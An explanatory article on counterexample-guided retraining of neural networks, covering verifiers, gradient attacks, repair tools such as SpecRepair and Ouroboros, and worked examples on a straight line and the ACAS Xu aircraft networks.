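# Counterexample-guided retraining of neural networks with a verifier in the loop

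## What is a counterexample-guided retraining loop?

Counterexample-guided retraining, also called counterexample-guided repair, is a method for making a neural network obey a stated rule on every input the rule covers. A search tool looks for an input on which the network breaks the rule. If it finds one, the developers retrain the network to behave correctly on that input, then search again. The loop ends when a search finds no violation. Some search tools can prove that none remain, which guarantees mathematically that the network obeys the rule. Others are faster but can't prove this. Researchers have mostly applied the method to small networks whose mistakes would have serious consequences, for example in aircraft.

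Ordinary training cannot give this kind of assurance, because it uses finitely many examples. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a database index, a network that takes a search key and predicts the record's position in the sorted database. People also look up keys that are not in the database, and there are infinitely many of those, so no training set covers them all. Clean data does not help much either, because a network trained only on examples from an increasing function may still decrease between those examples.

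A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes another list $y$ through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some numbers, adds some constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. In most work on this subject, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, written $\theta$. Training means choosing $\theta$ to make a loss $J(\theta)$, usually the average error on the training examples, small. Because all inputs share the same weights, changing them to correct the output at one point generally shifts it at many others.

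### Properties, counterexamples and the tools that find them

A property consists of a set of inputs $X$ and the outputs allowed on them. The network satisfies the property if it gives an allowed output for every $x$ in $X$. A specification is a set of properties, all of which the network must satisfy. For the database index, Wei and colleagues write one property for each gap between neighbouring keys. For any key in the gap, the predicted position may fall at most $\varepsilon$ slots outside the range between the two neighbours' positions. The user picks $\varepsilon$.

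A counterexample is an input inside $X$ on which the network gives a forbidden output. A yes-or-no test for forbidden outputs is hard for an optimiser to use, so *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses a satisfaction function $f_{\text{sat}}$, which computes a number from the output that is zero or more exactly when the output is allowed. For example, if the rule is that $y$ may be at most 1.5, the function can be $1.5 - y$. A negative value marks a violation, and its size measures how bad the violation is. However, the definition only fixes the sign, so $3 - 2y$ is equally valid even though it doubles the size of every violation. "The worst counterexample" therefore means the worst according to the function the developers chose.

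A verifier is a tool that either proves a property for every input in $X$ or reports that it cannot, often with a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier that writes the network's arithmetic as a system of constraints and adds the constraint that the output is forbidden. A solution to the system is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds everywhere in $X$. Solving the system is hard because each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations. Reluplex splits into cases only when it has to, and in practice it skips most of the combinations.

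An attack, by contrast, can find counterexamples but can never prove there are none. A typical attack starts at a random point in $X$ and follows the slope of the satisfaction function downhill until the value turns negative or time runs out. Any counterexample it finds is real and can be checked by running the network on that input. Papers from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proving programs correct, call an attack a falsifier.

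Verifiers also differ in which counterexample they return. An early-exit verifier stops at the first one it finds, while an optimal verifier continues until it finds the one with the largest violation.

The words "sound" and "complete" cause some confusion because papers use them in two senses. Most papers apply them to certification, where a sound verifier never certifies a property that fails, and a complete one always reaches the right answer given enough time. *DeepSafe* (2017), a paper on checking whether small input changes can alter a network's answer, calls Reluplex sound and complete in this sense. Boetius and colleagues apply the words to the search for counterexamples. Their searcher is sound if the network can produce the satisfaction values it reports (or if those values are at least no lower than the true minimum), and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

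The meanings of "sound" and "complete" are nearly swapped between the two usages. A searcher that is complete in the sense of Boetius and colleagues cannot miss a violation, which is what makes a certificate sound in the usual sense. Boetius and colleagues also describe an attack as sound but incomplete, which could mislead a reader thinking of certification, since an attack certifies nothing. From here on, both words have the certification sense.

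### The repair problem

With these pieces, the goal fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\text{sat}}(\text{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in X$$

The goal is to find the weights with the lowest training loss among all those that satisfy the property. Without the loss term, a network that ignored its input and always gave the same harmless answer would count as a perfect repair. Some researchers instead define $J$ as the distance between the new and old weights, also to keep the network useful.

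The requirement "for every $x \in X$" makes the problem difficult because each input adds its own constraint on the weights. If $X$ is the interval from 0 to 2, there are infinitely many constraints, so no training procedure can check them one at a time. Mathematicians call this a robust optimisation problem, meaning that the solution must satisfy the constraints for every possible value of something the optimiser doesn't control, in this case the input.

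Requiring the minimum of $f_{\text{sat}}$ over $X$ to be at least zero replaces the infinitely many constraints with a single equivalent one. The problem is still hard, because finding that minimum is the entire verification problem, and training would have to solve it again every time the weights changed.

The loop gets around this by keeping a short list. It starts with no constraints at all, and adds one only when the verifier has found an input where the current network fails. At every stage the retraining therefore faces a finite problem. Spelled out for one property, and with an optimal verifier, the procedure that Boetius and colleagues analyse runs as follows:

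1. Train the network to minimise $J$, with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Have the verifier find the input in $X$ where $f_{\text{sat}}$ is lowest.
3. If that lowest value is zero or more, stop. The network satisfies the property.
4. Otherwise add the input to the list.
5. Retrain: minimise $J$ again, subject to $f_{\text{sat}} \ge 0$ at every input on the list. Then go back to step 2.

Step 5, the removal step, must fix every counterexample on the list, so it is not complete if the retrained network still fails on an old one. If the specification has several properties, the verifier checks each one separately, and the list holds constraints from all of them. In many applications, step 1 has already happened, and the developers start from a finished network that turned out to be faulty. The slides for Boetius and colleagues' conference talk summarize the loop in three lines of pseudocode: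 while the network is unsafe, find counterexamples, then remove them.

If the loop finishes, working from an incomplete list of constraints gives a result as good as working from the full, infinite list. Leaving constraints out can only make the problem easier, so the best loss under the short list is never higher than the best loss under the full one. If the network that is best under the short list passes the verifier, it satisfies all the constraints, including the unlisted ones, and no other network that satisfies them can have a lower loss. Boetius and colleagues prove this in general. The proof assumes that step 5 finds at least a local minimum, but ordinary training only gets near one.

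For ordinary networks, no proof guarantees that the loop will finish. Retraining can also cause regressions, where a property or an input that was correct before fails afterwards. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining because, they say, it changes a controller's behaviour globally and may introduce new failures. They use a kind of controller that amounts to a logic circuit, and patch only the regions where it goes wrong.

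### One full run

A straight line is the smallest example that shows every step. The "network" is $y = ax + b$, with weights $a$ and $b$, and the two training points are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The loss is the sum of squared errors at those points. The property is that $y$ is at most 1.5 for every $x$ from 0 to 2, so the satisfaction function is $1.5 - y$.

Training without constraints gives $y = x$, which fits both points with zero loss. The verifier then searches the interval for the lowest value of the satisfaction function, $1.5 - x$. Every input above 1.5 is a counterexample, and an early-exit verifier might return any of them. The worst is $x = 2$, where the output is 2 and the satisfaction function is $-0.5$. The training data stops at $x = 1$, so it contains none of these counterexamples.

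So $x = 2$ goes on the list and brings the constraint $2a + b \le 1.5$. The best line will use up all the room it has, which means $b = 1.5 - 2a$. The error at $x = 0$ is then $1.5 - 2a$ and the error at $x = 1$ is $0.5 - a$ in size and sign reversed or not, it makes no difference once squared. The loss becomes

$$(1.5 - 2a)^2 + (0.5 - a)^2$$

and setting its derivative, $10a - 7$, to zero gives $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$. The new line is $y = 0.7x + 0.1$.

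On the second check, the satisfaction function is $1.4 - 0.7x$. Its lowest value on the interval is again at $x = 2$ but is now 0, so the loop stops after one counterexample. The line now misses the first training point by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, which raises the loss from 0 to $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. By the argument about short lists, no line that satisfies the rule can have a lower loss.

Two problems in this run carry over to real networks. The repair worsened the fit at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where nothing had been wrong. The final line also touches the limit, so a rounding error could push it over. To leave some margin, Boetius and colleagues ask for a satisfaction value slightly above zero, such as 0.0001, in their experiments.

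This speed does not carry over to networks with ReLUs. One constraint was enough here because a straight line over an interval always has its highest point at one end, so a verifier needs to check only $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. Boetius and colleagues use the same fact for linear models with more inputs, where the worst case is at a corner of the input set. A network with ReLUs can have its worst case anywhere in the interior, and retraining can move it.

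### The aircraft networks everybody tests on

The most common test case in this field is a set of 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. As Katz and colleagues describe them, each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. The designers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of the previous advice (five options) and the time until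 the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

Testers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Because the inputs are continuous, simulation cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and used Reluplex to check them.

Their second property, $\phi_2$, is the one that repair papers like to use. It covers encounters where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 km), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's is at most 60. In that situation "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score; that is, staying on course must not come out as the worst option. A suitable satisfaction function is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". (Boetius and colleagues print the maximum over all five scores.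 That version could never go negative, so the other four must be what they mean.)

Reluplex found counterexamples to $\phi_2$ on 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Boetius and colleagues count 34 networks that violate the property and repair all of them. They did not have the original training data, so they sampled inputs at random and used the faulty network's scores as the correct answers. Their $J$ therefore rewards staying close to the old behaviour wherever this does not violate the property.

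Violating $\phi_2$ may not be a fault. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Whether repairing a network to satisfy $\phi_2$ improves safety depends on whether $\phi_2$ is the right requirement. For another property, $\phi_8$, the counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

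The networks are tiny by current standards, but they were still among the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

### Where the loop came from

The earliest version for neural networks is in Pulina and Tacchella (2010), *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network had three hidden neurons and used the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. In all 141 training examples, that position was within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they wanted to prove that the predictions would never fall outside that range. The tightest bound they could prove for the trained network was 0.575 metres.

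Their verifier worked on a coarse approximation of the network, so it sometimes produced spurious counterexamples, which are inputs that broke the rule in the approximation but not in the network itself. They retrained on these, while a genuine counterexample ended the run with a verdict of unsafe. When they took the correct answer for one spurious counterexample from a simulator and added it to the training data, the provable range shrank to 0.4 metres. Ten comparison networks, each trained with one extra random point instead, reached between 0.47 and 0.6 metres. A second counterexample reduced the range to 0.355 metres, almost the target. In a fully automatic version, which used the network's own output in place of the simulator's answer, the range was 0.450 metres.

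Pulina and Tacchella tested only one task on a very small network, and they had no theory of why the method worked. Still, the comparison with random points is a fair test, and it favours the counterexamples. They also saw regressions straight away. In some cases, adding a single training point left the verifier unable to confirm a range it had proved before.

Pulina and Tacchella noticed that their procedure resembled counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for writing programs automatically. In CEGIS, a learner proposes a program, and a verifier either accepts it or returns an input on which it fails, which the learner must handle in its next proposal. A network's weights can take the place of the program. The match is imperfect because the known guarantees that CEGIS stops apply to finite sets of inputs, and a network's inputs usually form a continuum. Boetius and colleagues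 credit Goldberger and colleagues (2020) with first describing the loop for neural networks in roughly its present general form.

The loop's other origin is adversarial training. In the mid-2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and Goodfellow and colleagues began training networks on such altered images. Boetius and colleagues treat this as the same loop with an attack in place of the verifier. An attack can't prove that no counterexamples remain, but it works on networks far too large for any verifier. That is why the version used on language models, in which a red team of people or other models looks for failures, comes from adversarial training.

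## How does retraining remove a counterexample, and how much weight should each one get?

Developers can remove a counterexample in three ways. They can add it to the training data with a corrected label, add a penalty to the loss that grows with the violation, or impose the allowed output as a hard constraint that the optimiser must satisfy. The straight-line example used a hard constraint, which was easy because a line has only two weights and the best solution takes a few lines of algebra. Standard training software for neural networks lowers a loss in many small steps and has no way to specify a constraint, so most tools use labels or penalties instead. Developers then have to choose each counterexample's weight, which is how much it counts relative to the ordinary training data. This weight is distinct from the network's own weights $\theta$.

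### Adding the point to the training data

A label is the output that the training data gives as correct for an input. In the straight-line example, the line $y = x$ gives 2 at $x = 2$, where the limit is 1.5. Adding $x = 2$ with the label 1.5 to the two original points and fitting the line again lowers the output there to about 1.583, which still breaks the rule.

The reason is that a least-squares fit is a compromise between all the points. Of all the lines that have height $t$ at $x = 2$, the best one has a loss of $0.2(2-t)^2$ on the two original points. Adding $n$ copies of the counterexample, each with label $L$, makes the total loss

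$$0.2(2-t)^2 + n(t-L)^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$t = \frac{0.4 + nL}{0.2 + n}.$$

If the label is 1.5, the remaining violation is $0.1/(0.2+n)$. It shrinks as the number of copies grows but never reaches zero.

| Copies | Label | Output at $x = 2$ | Loss on the two original points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.583 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.510 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.500 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.412 | 0.069 |
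| 1 | 1.0 | 1.167 | 0.139 |

A single copy with the label 1.4 gives exactly 1.5 and the same line, $y = 0.7x + 0.1$, as the hard constraint. But 1.4 is only right for this data and this number of copies; with ten copies, the right label would be 1.49. For a real network, nobody knows the right offset in advance. If the label is too low or there are too many copies, the fit at the original points is worse than necessary, as in the last two rows.

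A neural network is more flexible than a line. If it is large enough, it can pass through both the old points and the new one, and then the label 1.5 is good enough. The fit is still a compromise if the network is too small, training stops early, or the original data contradicts the rule.

### Where the corrected label comes from

Sometimes the correct output for a counterexample is known. For the database index that Wei and colleagues studied, the sorted data gives it, and Pulina and Tacchella could get it from a simulator. Often, though, only the property limits the output, and it allows many values. If the output must stay below 10 and the network gives 20, then 3, 7 and 9.9 are all acceptable labels.

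Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, choose the allowed output closest to the one the network gave, to change the network's behaviour as little as possible. Finding this output is a quadratic program, which here means minimising a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. Standard software does this quickly.

The test case is a household robot. A small network takes 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the nearest child, and scores eight actions by how appropriate they would be. The training data consists of 11,050 scenes with average ratings from online volunteers or workers. The first property requires that when a child is within 0.6 metres, no action scores lower than mopping the floor. Suppose the network scores mopping at 0.5 in such a scene, and the lowest of the other actions scores 0.3. The closest allowed output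 puts both at 0.4, so the new label lowers the score for mopping but also raises the score of an action that had nothing wrong with it.

A more serious difficulty is that the closest allowed output always lies on the limit, like the label 1.5 in the straight-line example, where one copy was not enough. Zavatteri and colleagues add many more points. Their verifier returns up to 50 counterexamples per round. They draw 20 random samples around each corrected counterexample and keep only those that satisfy the property, so a round can add up to 1,050 input-output pairs. Most of the samples they keep lie inside the allowed region, so they should have much the same effect as the label 1.4. However, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, while all the inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, so many of the samples are far from the counterexample.

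After each round, a new network is trained from random starting weights. In the experiments, all 15 combinations of five network shapes and three learning rates eventually passed verification for the first property, after 16 to 65 rounds. The error on test data hardly changed, ranging from 0.059 to 0.066 before these rounds and from 0.061 to 0.067 after them.

Retraining was less predictable for the second property, which says that mopping with a person within 0.6 metres must never score higher than mopping with an animal within 0.6 metres. All 15 combinations passed again, some after only two rounds. The slowest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. The loop had by then added 118,480 pairs to a training set of 8,840, or about 13 artificial pairs for every real one. The three runs that added fewer than 130 pairs all ended with an error of 0.066.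 This doesn't prove that the extra pairs caused the higher error, because a network that fits the property poorly will also need more rounds. But the method only ever adds pairs, so the real data has less and less influence the longer the loop runs.

The original ratings also made the task harder. About 2% of the scenes have a child within 0.6 metres, and in three quarters of those the raters did not put mopping last. The added pairs therefore had to outweigh real data that broke the rule.

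### Several points from one counterexample

Wei and colleagues' system, *Ouroboros*, also adds more than the verifier's single counterexample. They argue that this is useful because a network can break a property in many parts of the input space, and one counterexample reveals only one of them. The counterexample may also be an outlier that gives little information about where the boundary between allowed and forbidden behaviour lies.

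The modified verifier keeps searching after it finds the first counterexample and returns several from different parts of the input space. A generator then samples more inputs around each one, on both sides of the boundary, and adds them to the training data for the next round.

The second change, early rejection, saves verification time. After retraining, *Ouroboros* first runs the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If the network still fails on them, the system returns to training without attempting a full proof. When a network satisfies almost all of its properties, the system also freezes the early layers and retrains only the later ones.

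Wei and colleagues compared this with the plain loop on five computer-systems tasks. On average *Ouroboros* was 2.8 times as fast, but the tasks differed a lot:

| Task of the network | Plain loop | *Ouroboros* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record in a database | 47 s | 47 s | 1.0 |
| Predict how long a program will need a piece of memory | 175 s | 25 s | 7.0 |
| Estimate how many rows a query returns | 114 s | 43 s | 2.7 |
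| Predict the delay of a storage device | 90 s | 47 s | 1.9 |
| Test whether an item belongs to a set | over 600 s | 474 s | over 1.3 |

Without the memory task, the average is about 1.7. The database network gained nothing because its largest part already satisfied its properties after the first round of ordinary training.

Most of the improvement came from the sampling. On the memory task, sampling alone cut the time from 175 seconds to 14, and adding early rejection raised it to 25. Early rejection helped on the set-membership task, where verification is slow, reducing the time from 521 seconds to 474. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed within two percentage points of that of normally trained networks on the four tasks where Wei and colleagues measured it, so the additional points did little harm there, unlike in the robot's worst runs.

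A simpler approach is to train on noisy copies of each counterexample. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to prove that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a chain of vehicles, drones or power inverters. They add random noise to each counterexample to make 20 variants, so that the network learns to behave smoothly around the point instead of just memorising it. Twenty variants are a tiny addition to the starting set of 30,000 examples. The three applications needed two, three and six rounds. The experiments vary the size of the chain but not the number of variants, so they don't show whether 20 is a good choice.

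Adding noise to an input is safer with the loss that Zhou and colleagues use than with labels. Their loss measures how far each point violates the required inequality, and they can compute it for any input. A label copied from one input to a slightly different one might be wrong.

### Penalising the violation

A loss of this kind needs no label, so Wei and colleagues use it as a fallback when they don't know the right output. If the output $f(x)$ should be at most 10, they add $\max(f(x) - 10,\, 0)$ to the loss. This term is zero whenever the output is within the limit.

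In the straight-line example, the violation at $x = 2$ is $t - 1.5$. If the penalty is proportional to the violation and has weight $\mu$, training minimises

$$0.2(2-t)^2 + \mu \max(0,\, t - 1.5).$$

As long as the line is above the limit, the minimum is at $t = 2 - 2.5\mu$. A weight of 0.1 gives 1.75, and a weight of 0.2 gives exactly 1.5. Raising the weight further changes nothing, because at 1.5 there is no penalty left to reduce. The threshold is 0.2 because the original loss falls at that rate as the line goes over the limit. Moving from 1.5 to 1.51 lowers the loss on the two original points by about 0.002, so the penalty has to add at least that much.

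By contrast, a squared penalty, $\mu(t-1.5)^2$ above the limit, has the same effect as adding $\mu$ copies of the point with the label 1.5. It leaves a violation of $0.1/(0.2+\mu)$, which is above zero for every finite weight $\mu$, because the square of a small violation adds almost nothing to the loss.

The threshold also depends on how the developers scale the satisfaction function. If they use $3 - 2y$ instead of $1.5 - y$, a weight of 0.1 is enough. With a real network, they can't work out the threshold by hand, and it differs from one counterexample to the next.

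Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, therefore let the weights grow until they are large enough. Their tool uses the proportional penalty and carries out the removal step as follows:

1. Give every counterexample a weight of 1.
2. Continue training the current network on the ordinary loss plus each counterexample's violation multiplied by its weight.
3. Run the network on all the counterexamples, and double the weight of each one that still fails.
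4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until none fails.

The tool looks for new counterexamples only after that. Each counterexample has its own weight, so one that is hard to remove doesn't raise the weights of the others.

For the straight line, the starting weight of 1 is above the threshold, so one round of training is enough. Boetius and colleagues started at 1/16 in their later experiments. With that starting weight, the line would need three rounds, at weights of 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, which would give outputs of about 1.84, 1.69 and 1.5. They recommend matching the starting weight to the size of the violations, and expect this to improve the repaired network's accuracy more than changing how counterexamples are found.

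A penalty also selects one of the many corrections the property allows, though less visibly than a label does. For the aircraft property $\phi_2$, reducing the violation means lowering the score for "clear of conflict" and raising whichever other score is currently highest. The closest-output rule would change the same two scores.

Retraining cannot remove some counterexamples, however much weight they get. Training uses the gradient of the loss to decide how to change the network's parameters. If the relevant ReLUs are all off at the counterexample, small changes to the parameters don't affect the output there, so the gradient is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a larger weight. Boetius and colleagues constructed a small network where this happens, and note that adding labelled data fails on it too. In their experiments with ordinary networks, some repairs also failed because the removal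 step could not fix every counterexample on the list. On a network that predicts particle collisions, 88% to 90% of repairs succeeded, depending on which tool supplied the counterexamples.

### How well SpecRepair works

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared *SpecRepair* with three other tools on 36 repair tasks for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a three-hour limit for each task. nRepair leaves the original network in place and sends the problematic inputs to a modified copy. DL2 adds the rules to the training loss with a fixed weight, for which they tried five values between 0.01 and 0.5. Minimal modification uses a verifier to calculate new network weights directly.

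| Tool | Tasks repaired | Same advice as the original network (median) | Average change in the scores (median) | Time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | time limit reached |

nRepair was much faster and repaired one more network, but it changed the advice on about one input in eight and distorted the scores badly. *SpecRepair* left nearly everything else as it was, which is the purpose of keeping the ordinary loss in the training. Of its eight failures, six ran out of time and in two the verifier could not reach a verdict.

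One bad result doesn't show up in the median. After *SpecRepair* fixed one of the networks, the repaired network gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. A shift that small can change the advice only where the best scores were almost equal. The repair still counts as a success because the network satisfies $\phi_2$, which doesn't limit how often the advice may change.

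DL2's poor result is weak evidence against fixed weights, because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute it to other parts of DL2's design. The tool has a built-in loss meant for classification, and it runs for a set number of steps whether or not the repair has worked. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, DL2 repaired all 100 cases and *SpecRepair* repaired 88. *SpecRepair* had better accuracy afterwards, though (69.6% against 61.8%), and took about a sixth of the time.

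In experiments with handwritten digits, repair reduced accuracy more or failed more often as the number of constraints grew. Each constraint required that small changes to a given image not change the network's answer. The network started with an accuracy of 97.8%. When *SpecRepair* handled 100 images one at a time, it repaired the network for all of them, and the median accuracy afterwards was 96.0%. With ten images at once, it succeeded in all ten groups, but accuracy dropped to 93.1%. With 25 at once, it succeeded in three groups out of four.

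### Hard constraints, and how the three methods compare

With penalties and labels, developers have to find the right strength by trial and error. A hard constraint has no weight to choose, because the solver cannot return a network that breaks it, but solving the problem takes a lot of computation. Minimal modification uses hard constraints for neural networks, and even on the small aircraft networks it reached the time limit on every task.

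The computation is easy for straight lines, and Boetius and colleagues used this to compare all three methods on the same task. In some database indexes, a small network picks a block of keys, and a straight line then predicts the position within that block. Each line covers about 19,000 keys and has one property per key that limits the error. Each property needs only two constraints, one for each end of the interval, so the whole repair becomes one quadratic program without a loop.

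They tried to repair 100 of these lines, with a maximum error of 100 or 150 positions. The numbers below include lines that needed no repair.

| Removal method | Satisfied, maximum error 100 | Satisfied, maximum error 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data (an early version of *Ouroboros*) | 30 | 77 |
| Growing penalty (*SpecRepair*) | 58 | 94 |
| Hard constraints | 72 | 97 |

The quadratic program finds a solution whenever one exists (with a small safety margin), so the other 28 lines in the stricter test could not have satisfied the property. Of the 72 that could, the penalty missed 14 and labelled data missed 42. The small example would suggest this result, since one extra point hardly moves a line fitted to 19,000 others. The comparison is not entirely even, because Boetius and colleagues had to write their own version of the early *Ouroboros*, whose code was not public. They also allowed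 it five rounds and *SpecRepair* only two, which makes the penalty's lead more impressive.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite, that labels worked better than penalties, when they trained a neural network as a database index. The network had four layers of 128 units and learned the positions of 145,000 keys. Training with labelled counterexamples produced a verified network after 4 hours, while training with a penalty had not produced one when they stopped it after 24 hours.

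But *SpecRepair* penalises the network's actual output at single counterexamples, whereas Wei and colleagues penalised a certified bound on the output over a whole region. Such a bound is usually looser than the true worst case. They also squared the penalty, and in the straight-line example a squared penalty never removes the violation completely. Their result is a reason to prefer labelled data to that particular penalty on an index with one input, where the correct labels are known, but it doesn't show how *SpecRepair*'s growing weights would have done on the same network.

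## Should counterexamples come from attacks or from verifiers?

Experiments so far favour using both, starting with an attack and switching to a verifier once the attack stops finding counterexamples. The verifier's remaining work depends on what the attack misses.

### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works much like training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead:

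1. Pick a random input in $X$.
2. Run the network on it. If the satisfaction function is negative, return the input as a counterexample.
3. Compute the gradient of the satisfaction function with respect to the input. It shows, for each input number, whether raising it would raise or lower the function.
4. Move each input number a small step in the direction that lowers the function.
5. If the new input lies outside $X$, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
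6. Go back to step 2. After a set number of steps, start again from another random input.

For the function $y = x$ with an output limit of 1.5, PGD always finds a counterexample. Starting from $x = 0.4$ with steps of 0.5, it reaches $x = 1.9$ after three steps, where the output is over the limit.

A ReLU network can have several peaks. Suppose the output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, falls back to 0 at $x = 1.6$, then rises to 1.6 at $x = 1.8$ and returns to 0 at $x = 2$. Only the narrow second peak exceeds the limit of 1.5. PGD started anywhere below 1.6 climbs the first peak and stays there, because every small step away lowers the output. Only a fifth of the starting points lead to the second peak, so ten random starts all miss it about 11% of the time.

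A random start is much less likely to be good when the network has more inputs. If the good starting points cover a fifth of the range in each of ten inputs, about one random start in ten million is good. No practical number of restarts makes up for odds this low, although *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against networks trained to resist them.

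Even from a good starting point, an attack may miss the counterexamples. In this example, they lie between 1.7875 and 1.8125. With steps of 0.1, an attack that starts at 1.65 moves to 1.75 and then alternates between 1.85 and 1.75 without ever reaching a counterexample. Where all the relevant ReLUs are off, the gradient is zero and PGD does not move at all.

### How a verifier searches

Most of today's leading verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a certified bound, which is a limit on the network's output that provably holds for every input in a region. If the bound for all of $X$ satisfies the property, the verifier is done. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing an input's range or by treating a ReLU's on and off states as separate cases. Bounds are usually tighter on smaller parts, so the verifier can prove the property for some parts and split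 the rest again.

This method cannot miss the narrow peak at 1.8. Any region that contains the peak has a bound above 1.5, so the verifier can't discard that region and has to keep splitting until it finds a real violation.

The search can also run out of time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, leaving some questions open. In the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time needed grows quickly with network size, which a later section covers.

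### False counterexamples

To compute bounds quickly, verifiers replace the network with a simpler approximation whose outputs are at least as bad as the real ones. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) explains that a proof for the approximation therefore also holds for the network. But a counterexample for the approximation may be spurious, meaning that it is not a counterexample for the network, as was true of some that Pulina and Tacchella's verifier reported.

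For example, the network $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ from −1 to 1 and again with the limit 1.5, equals $1 - |x|$, so its output never exceeds 1 and the property holds. A verifier might replace each ReLU with a straight line that never lies above it, using 0 for the first and $-x$ for the second. This gives the bound $y \le 1 + x$, which reaches 2 at $x = 1$. The verifier would then flag $x = 1$ as a possible violation, although the network's real output there is 0. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ lets the verifier prove the property, because in each half one ReLU is on and the other is off, so the bound is exact and never exceeds 1.

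Finding the suspicious point takes little computation because a linear bound over a box is always worst at a corner. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses such points to guide the next split. This use is safe because it doesn't require the network to fail at those points.

In a retraining loop, the effect of a spurious counterexample depends on how the loop tries to remove it. A penalty on the network's actual output does nothing, because the violation at $x = 1$ is zero. The weights stay the same, and the verifier may return the same point in the next round. Adding the point to the training set with a label does change the training data. Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network became easier to verify after such training, although no one had shown that it ever broke the rule. A loop meant to remove real failures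 should run the network on every reported counterexample before training on it, which takes almost no time.

Rounding causes borderline cases that this check can't fully resolve. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside $X$. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof.

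### Does the worst counterexample help most?

Boetius and colleagues tested whether it is worth finding the worst counterexample in each round. They repaired four kinds of network:

| Task | Hidden layers | Repair cases | Requirement in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One convolutional layer with 8 filters, one layer of 80 ReLUs | 50 | 25 images stay correctly classified when each pixel changes by up to 0.03 |
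| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Six layers of 50 ReLUs | 34 | Property $\phi_2$ |
| Particle collisions | Two layers of 10 ReLUs | 100 | Ten inputs stay correctly classified under changes of up to 0.05 |
| Database index, first stage | Two layers of 16 ReLUs | 50 | The chosen block is at most one away from the right one |

They also repaired the 100 straight lines from the index's second stage, but used those to compare removal methods.

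For a fair comparison, the experiments used one tool, ERAN, as both the early-exit and the optimal verifier. Each search returned a single counterexample, and *SpecRepair*'s growing penalty removed it. The time limit was three hours for the digit and aircraft networks and one hour for the others.

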